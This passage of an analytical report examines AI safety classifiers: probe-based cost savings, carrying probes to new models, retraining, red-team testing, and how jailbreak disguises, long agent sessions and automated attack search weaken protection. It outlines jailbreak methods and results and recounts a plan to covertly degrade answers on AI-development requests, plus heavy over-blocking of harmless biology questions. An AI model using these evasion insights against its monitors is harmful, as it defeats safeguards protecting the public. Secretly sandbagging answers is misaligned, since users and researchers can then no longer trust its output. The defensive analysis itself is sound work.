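If a hurried repair wrongly blocked 10,000 extra requests a day for 60 days, it would block 600,000 in total. Three more days of work that halved the daily number would prevent about 300,000 of those blocks, but would leave the vulnerability unfixed, or the model offline, for three days longer. Anthropic hasn't published the numbers needed to judge whether it made this trade-off well.

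### Reusing the protected model's computations

A developer also pays to run a classifier on every exchange, which can cost far more over time than retraining. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether a classifier could reuse computation that the protected model had already done. They trained every version of the classifier on about 70,000 synthetic prompts from an early run of the recipe, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons.

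The researchers compared separate classifiers of several sizes with two ways of reusing the protected model. One was a probe. The other retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier, leaving the original layer unchanged so that the model's answers to users stayed the same. They tested the classifiers on about 6,500 attack prompts, including 2,500 that human attackers had used to get harmful answers, and measured how many prompts each classifier caught at false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%.

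The table lists the main results from best to worst. Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret, so the costs marked with an asterisk are only illustrative.

| Classifier | Extra computation, as % of the protected model's | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Large separate model | 25 | Slightly below a full-size classifier |
| One retrained layer | 4.25* | About the same as the large separate model |
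| Medium separate model | 9 | Fewer than the large model |
| Probe with a running average | 0.1* | Between the medium and small models |
| Small separate model | 2 | Fewer than the medium model |
| Very small separate model | 0.6 | Fewer than the small model |
| Probe with a simple average | 0.1* | Fewer than the very small model |

Like Google DeepMind's averaging probe, the simple average did worse on long prompts. The better probe scored each token, kept a running average in which the newest token counted for half, and used the highest value that average reached. Retraining more than one layer brought no clear improvement.

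The researchers also used these classifiers as the first stage of a cascade whose second stage was as large as the protected model. The cost is

$$C=C_1+fC_2$$

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs of the two stages and *f* is the share of harmless prompts that reach the second. If *f* is 5%, a cascade that starts with the probe costs 0.1 + 5 = 5.1% of the protected model's computation. Starting with the retrained layer costs 9.25%, and starting with the large separate model costs 30%. The best first stages cut the cost of using the full-size classifier alone by more than a factor of ten, with no significant loss in attacks caught.

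An important limit of the study is that the people who wrote the attack prompts were trying to beat other classifiers and had no access to the ones being tested. Cunningham and colleagues later had people directly attack a system that included a probe, and the system held up well, but nobody has published a similar test of the retrained layer.

The study also suggests that a developer can't choose between these classifiers from training results alone. The retrained layer made much larger errors on ordinary synthetic data than separate models that caught as many unfamiliar attacks, so a developer who looked only at the synthetic data would have rejected the better option.

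### Moving to a new protected model

These savings come from reading one model's activations, which ties the classifier to that model, because a new model represents the same text with different activations. A developer can reuse an external classifier with the new model, but its thresholds may no longer fit. Suppose a harmless answer from the old model scores 0.3 and a harmful one 0.9, with the threshold at 0.5. If the new model writes in more technical detail, its versions of those answers might score 0.6 and 0.95. The classifier still scores the harmful answer higher, but the system blocks both because both scores are above the threshold.

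Refitting a probe takes little compute once the training data exist. Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their examples for the Claude Sonnet 4 probe. They found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to store and reload them, and they could test many versions of a probe on the same activations. Most of the compute therefore goes to running the protected model over the examples.

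A developer may sometimes be able to skip even this. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four open models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model. One successor had been further trained as a chatbot, and the other had been trained on a stronger model's written reasoning.

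He measured the result with AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUC fell by at most 0.015 and sometimes rose.

That is encouraging for small updates, but AUC measures only how well the probes rank prompts, so it would not reveal the threshold problem. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in a second collection. A developer who reused a probe without checking it on new traffic could block many innocent people.

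Probes don't carry over so easily between unrelated models. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared probes for four model families and found that their directions had almost nothing in common. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) work around this by describing each text by its angles to a fixed set of reference texts instead of by raw activations. Probes moved to another model this way kept, on average, at least 85% of their advantage over guessing. At 85%, an AUC of 0.95 would fall to about 0.88, a large loss for a safeguard that has to catch nearly every attack. The method also fails outright in some cases, so refitting is safer for a developer who already has the data.

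### Whether retraining weakens earlier protection

A neural network that trains on new material can lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) notes that researchers studying it often assume the old training data are unavailable. But a developer who uses the recipe still has the old examples, or can generate similar ones from the old rules, and can train a new classifier on the old and new examples together.

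Sangfor does something similar. After six rounds, its classifier's F1 on each of the five earlier threats was within 0.6 points of its score when it first learned that threat. Scores on general safety benchmarks also mostly held up, although one fell four points in the fourth round and later regained most of them.

Sangfor's release rule would have allowed a much larger drop. A new version can be released if its F1 on each earlier threat is no more than 5 points below the previous version's. Five releases in a row could therefore lose 25 points in total without breaking the rule, so a developer should also compare each version with the best earlier one.

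More worryingly, the classifier did worse on an attack it had not yet learned. In the fifth round, extra training raised F1 on all five threats that Sangfor had covered by then, but F1 fell from 73.2 to 68.7 on requests disguised in mathematical notation, which the company added only in the next round. Retraining on old examples can't prevent this kind of loss, and developers can't test for it on disguises that nobody has thought of yet.

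Adjusting the existing classifier is sometimes faster than training a new one. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updates its classifier on new jailbreaks and reports a median F1 of 85% on the original kinds of prompt afterward, which it describes as minimal forgetting. When Ming and colleagues tested the same method, it scored below their own system on all six of their threats.

There is less evidence about Anthropic's classifiers. Sharma and colleagues recommend testing whether a new classifier that looks better overall handles some kinds of attack worse. For instance, suppose an old classifier misses 2% of ciphers and 10% of role-play attacks, and its replacement misses 8% and 1%. The average miss rate falls from 6% to 4.5%, but ciphers become four times as likely to work, so an attacker would switch to them. Anthropic's account of the June 2026 repair has no breakdown by kind of attack.

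### How much testing to repeat

The amount of new testing should depend on the change. If a developer only lowers a threshold, the system still blocks everything it blocked before, so the developer mainly needs to measure false alarms. But retraining makes the earlier attack tests out of date.

Automated tests are quick enough to repeat after every retraining. In Anthropic's 2025 test, evaluating the retrained classifier took one to two hours. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a team that relies only on synthetic tests may build a classifier that does well only on those tests, so people still need to attack it periodically. They also recommend testing the whole system to catch faults like the one in the prototype's serving system.

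Repeating the human tests in full after every repair is impractical. The prototype's bounty ran for two months, so a developer who ran another before releasing a repair would leave a known vulnerability open for that long. Anthropic made a reasonable compromise by having CAISI test both the old and new cyber safeguards within the 18 days between the export controls and Anthropic's announcement that the government had lifted them.

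Human testing after a repair can reveal a large new weakness in a classifier, but even a full bounty can't rule out a small loss of strength. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe system and found one serious vulnerability. At that rate, finding ten would take more than 17,000 hours and would still give only a rough estimate of how often testers succeed. The developer would need a similar effort on the retrained version to compare the two.

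## Stronger protected models

Most reruns of the recipe also had to protect a stronger model than the previous run did. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues' prototype protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Less than two years later, Anthropic was protecting a model that outperformed experts on some biological tasks. Stronger models help developers write training data and build classifiers, but they give attackers better tools and make any harmful request the classifiers miss more dangerous.

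### What developers gain

A language model writes the recipe's training examples, so a better model should write better ones. For example, if a constitution allows questions about treating a poisoning but forbids questions about causing one, a weak model might write allowed questions that no doctor would ask and forbidden answers too vague to help anyone. A stronger model could write a toxicologist's question that is close to the boundary between allowed and forbidden but still has a clear label.

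This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. In their ablations, Sharma and colleagues varied the classifier's size and the amount of training data, but not the model that wrote the examples. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future classifiers could learn from synthetic examples aimed at the intended boundary and from data that better resembles real traffic, so they evidently thought better examples would still help.

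There is better evidence that small classifiers are improving. *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*, an article in The Decoder, describes a 3-billion-parameter classifier from the French company Mistral. Part of its training resembles the recipe, because Mistral had another language model rewrite safe text into unsafe variants. Shieldstral had an average F1 of 84.9 on text safety benchmarks, the same as the version of gpt-oss-safeguard with about 20 billion parameters. On rules that differed from its training categories, it scored 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for the larger model. These are Mistral's own figures on fixed tests, so they are weak evidence of how Shieldstral would perform against someone trying to get past it.

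A stronger protected model can also help check its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers to assess whether the conversation may be harmful. Claude replies with the kind of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier with written instructions had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

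The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't count harmful conversations that both missed. A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking, because it would stop 10,000 of every million harmless conversations. The system with a probe flagged about 500 of every million requests. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* notes that Anthropic uses self-assessment only to flag conversations for investigation, and relies on its real-time safeguards to block them.

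Self-assessment is also weak because an attacker who has tricked the model into answering a harmful question may have tricked it into judging the question harmless too. But Zhang and colleagues report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. For now, it helps the developer find failures to correct. If it became accurate enough to block conversations, it would compete with the recipe, because it uses an instruction instead of a classifier trained on generated examples.

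### The gap between the classifier and the model

A classifier that checks every exchange has to use little compute, so developers usually build it from a smaller model than the one it protects. The prototype's classifier was no smaller than the model it protected, but by the time Cunningham and colleagues tested their first exchange classifier, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku was protecting Claude Opus 4, a much larger and newer model.

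A classifier can often protect a model more capable than itself, because recognizing a subject is easier than mastering it. A pharmacist can tell that a document is about nerve agents without being able to make them. But if an attacker uses a code that the protected model can decode and the classifier can't, the classifier may not recognize the subject. It may also miss an unfamiliar dangerous method that the protected model works out and describes without the usual terms.

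One answer is to block whatever the classifier can't understand, as the instructions for the 2025 input classifier required. That rule blocks more harmless requests as users bring harder work to stronger models. The 2025 classifiers already blocked about a quarter of the questions in the harder chemistry test, and a researcher who uses a newer model for advanced work may ask almost only hard questions. Larger classifiers wrongly blocked fewer questions, but they cost more to run.

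A probe could avoid the gap because it reads the protected model's own activations. If the model has decoded a disguised question, its activations probably contain information about the real subject. So a probe could benefit from a stronger protected model without becoming larger. The evidence for this is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues' probe did well on old attacks, but Google DeepMind's probe often missed attacks rewritten as stories. Even if the activations contain the right information, the probe must have learned to find it.

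The model may also come to outperform the people who write the rules. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the best ones scored up to 60% higher than PhD-level experts on open-ended biology questions. Such a model could give information about a danger that nobody thought to put in the constitution. Broad rules help, because a rule against helping to produce a biological weapon covers new methods as well as old ones. But the classifier learns such a rule from examples, which may include only methods that the model generating them could describe.

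### How much ability a disguise costs

So far, attackers who disguise their requests have often had to accept worse answers. The two jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4 split each question into pieces within a longer text and made the model disguise its answer. The model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, fell from 74.2% to 49% with one jailbreak and 32.3% with the other.

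The loss is greater than these scores suggest, because each question has four options and guessing alone would score about 25%. If the model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its score *s* is

$$s=k+\frac{1-k}{4},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{s-0.25}{0.75}$$

By this estimate, Opus 4 could answer about 66% of the questions when asked plainly, 32% under the milder disguise and 10% under the harsher one. An attacker using the harsher disguise would have lost about 85% of the answers the model could give to plain questions.

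A stronger model may lose less accuracy when a jailbreak disguises a question. Reassembling a scattered question and answering in code are extra work, and a model that does both easily should make fewer mistakes in the science. The test covered only one model, from 2025, so it can't show whether the loss shrinks as models improve. But the loss clearly depends on the disguise, and Anthropic says jailbreaks have evolved to exploit new weaknesses as models have become more capable.

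The protection would weaken even if every model lost the same proportion of its ability. In AISI's biology test, experts scored 38%, so a model that did 60% better than the experts would score about 61%. The milder disguise cut Opus 4's score by about a third, and the same cut would leave the stronger model at about 40%, still slightly above the experts. The two tests are quite different, so this is only an illustration, but a disguise that makes one model nearly useless might leave a better one as helpful as a human expert.

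A classifier can miss a disguise without much danger if the disguise also ruins the model's answer. As models get better at handling disguises, fewer disguises will ruin the answer, so the developer will have to add more of them to the recipe's list of data variations and generate training examples for them.

### If a project takes fewer steps

In the toy model behind the concern with universal jailbreaks, an attacker must complete *n* independent steps, each with probability *p* of success, so the whole project succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. With a 60% chance at each of ten steps, the attacker would finish only 0.6% of the time.

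Suppose a stronger model can do more at once, so the project takes three steps instead of ten. With the same 60% chance per step, the attacker would finish 22% of the time, 36 times as often as with ten steps. This calculation extends Sharma and colleagues' toy model to a case they did not consider, and it is not a forecast.

Their own assumptions are more favorable to the attacker, because even a half-detailed answer may be enough. The table compares the results.

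| Chance of success at each step | Ten steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, as in the simple example | 0.6% | 22% |
| 77%, the average with the prototype's classifiers | 7% | 46% |
| 95%, with an unguarded model | 60% | 86% |

The classifiers cut the attacker's chance of finishing by a factor of about eight over ten steps, but by less than half over three. So a classifier with the same error rate could offer much less protection if the protected model did more of the work at each step and the attacker needed fewer steps.

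However, combining steps helps the attacker only if a large request gets past the classifier about as easily as a small one. If each combined step requires everything the separate steps did, its chance of success falls to about 18%, and the chance of completing all three is again 0.6%. A longer harmful answer also gives the output classifier more text in which to detect harm. The attacker gains more from a model that finds a shorter method than from one that describes the old method in a single answer.

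The assumption that steps are independent is even more doubtful, because a jailbreak that works on one question often works on similar ones. Suppose the attacker has a 60% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on every question, and otherwise gets nothing. His average chance per question is still 60%, but his chance of completing the whole project is also 60%, whether it has three steps or ten.

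Trying again also helps the attacker. With two independent attempts at each step, a 60% chance of success per step becomes 84%, and the chance of completing ten steps rises from 0.6% to about 17%. A novice has to notice a failure before he can try again. AISI found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. A guarded model should refuse to troubleshoot a weapon, but a question about a failed experiment may look harmless on its own. But each new attempt also gives the developer another chance to notice the attacker and ban the account.

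### Sessions that last for hours

The recipe began with classifiers for chatbots, which answer one message at a time. Models now also work as agents that use software tools for hours unaided. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December test in which two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network. The faster model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took a median of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens per run.

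AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The test therefore doesn't show that the public version of the model could do the same, but it gives a sense of how much text a classifier might have to judge. Cunningham and colleagues cut their test exchanges to 20,000 tokens. The total of 73.1 million tokens in AISI's test is more than 3,600 times that length, though some of it may be text that the model read more than once.

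The models also ran experiments on the systems they were attacking, built their own tools and devised new techniques. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier simulated networks, and a classifier's training data may contain nothing similar. Many of the individual actions, such as writing a small program to test how a server responds, are also normal work for a security engineer, so the harm may be clear only from the whole sequence.

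Ordinary conversations can have the same problem. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* points out that a model may respond properly at first, then give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context. The article also reports on a November 2026 Anthropic paper arguing that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations.

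Long sessions can help the defender as well as the attacker. A classifier that recognizes only 1% of an intruder's actions as harmful would have more than a 99% chance of catching at least one over 500 actions. But if it also wrongly flags 0.05% of a programmer's actions, it has a 22% chance of interrupting a 500-action job at least once. A false-alarm rate that few people would notice in a chatbot could make an agent very annoying to use. Both calculations assume that the actions are independent, which is too favorable to the defender because an intruder who has found a good disguise can keep using it.

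A developer could extend the recipe by writing rules about patterns of activity and generating whole sessions as training examples. Generating data has been one of the cheaper steps of the recipe, but for agents it might become one of the most expensive. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, so generating 10,000 such sessions would cost about $1.7 million. Shorter sessions or summaries would cost less, but they might leave out the gradual shift from harmless to harmful activity that the classifier needs to learn.

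Developers can also review sessions afterward instead of relying entirely on a classifier that blocks them as they happen. Self-assessment already does this for Claude. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists monitoring alongside safeguards that block requests. Monitoring can catch a pattern that isn't visible in any single exchange, but the attacker may already have what he wanted by the time anyone reviews the session.

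### How hard attackers have to work

As models have become stronger, the best-guarded ones have become harder to jailbreak. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later one. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models. The two findings are consistent, since 40 times ten minutes would be just under seven hours.

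The models and their safeguards changed at the same time, so these figures can't isolate the effect of greater capability. They suggest that developers improved safeguards faster than stronger models weakened them. But several hours of expert work is still very little for a government or a criminal group. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also acknowledges that testers found ways to bypass every system, and that protection varies between companies.

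A test from July 2026 shows how large that variation can be. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly known jailbreak techniques and ran 1,500 of the resulting attacks against each of four leading models. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or cybersecurity. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, while FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 on each of the other two models without success.

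These results show that a highly capable model can be much harder to jailbreak than its competitors. They are weaker evidence for the recipe itself, because GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well and OpenAI seems to get its training data differently. FAR.AI also published its results before Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology classifier, when the model still blocked almost every biology question, so part of its success in that domain may have come from how much it refused. The test used only known techniques, so FAR.AI presents it as a minimum standard, not as proof that a model is secure.

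Attackers can also automate their search for new techniques. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported in 2026 that a fully automated attack found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's and OpenAI's deployed classifiers. The attack took months to develop, so it is probably beyond the less skilled attackers these classifiers are mainly meant to stop. AISI concluded that better classifiers alone may not be enough and recommended that developers also look for suspicious patterns across many exchanges.

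As models get better at this kind of research, the hours human testers need will become a less useful measure of security. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the simulated network cost about $11 an hour, while the prototype's bounty paid people about $20 an hour. Breaking into a network is a different task from beating a classifier, and OpenAI's safeguards should stop the public from using the model for either. But someone with access to a capable model without such safeguards could replace a good deal of expert time with computing power.

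Developers can run the same kind of search first. They have unguarded models, can see the classifier's exact scores, and can add successful attacks to the training data before release. Stronger models should make this part of the recipe work better if the developer filters out poor attacks, but an attacker still needs only one technique that the developer's search missed.

### Why developers block more on stronger models

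A developer has reason to block more harmless requests when the protected model is more capable, even if the classifier is just as accurate. In the earlier formula, a stronger model raises *C*, which measures how much worse it is to help an attacker than to block a legitimate user. If *C* rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the developer should start blocking at a risk of about 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

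Some evidence suggests that models already give novices real help. AISI asked people without scientific expertise to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet. Writing a protocol is much easier than carrying it out, but this result is a reason to set *C* higher for stronger models.

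Anthropic's 2026 models follow this pattern. Fable 5.1 blocks more defensive security work than the less capable Opus 5, and the original Fable 5 blocked nearly all biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" sent a user to a weaker model the day after the launch. Anthropic soon corrected that mistake but kept its generally cautious approach.

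Anthropic also restricted help with developing advanced language models, a subject unrelated to weapons or hacking. At launch, it planned to give deliberately worse answers to requests that seemed to have this aim, without telling users. Critics objected that academic researchers could no longer trust their tests of the model. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic changed the plan the next day and said it would openly send such requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

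For these rules, a model's lead over the alternatives matters more than its absolute capability. An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can try a model with weaker safeguards, so a refusal does the most good when no other model could have helped him. That lead may not last long, since AISI, citing outside data, put open models only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Once people can get the same help from an open model without safeguards, the developer has less reason to keep blocking it. If a model's lead lasts four to eight months, a two-week repair like the one in June takes up 6% to 12% of the time in which the classifier matters most.
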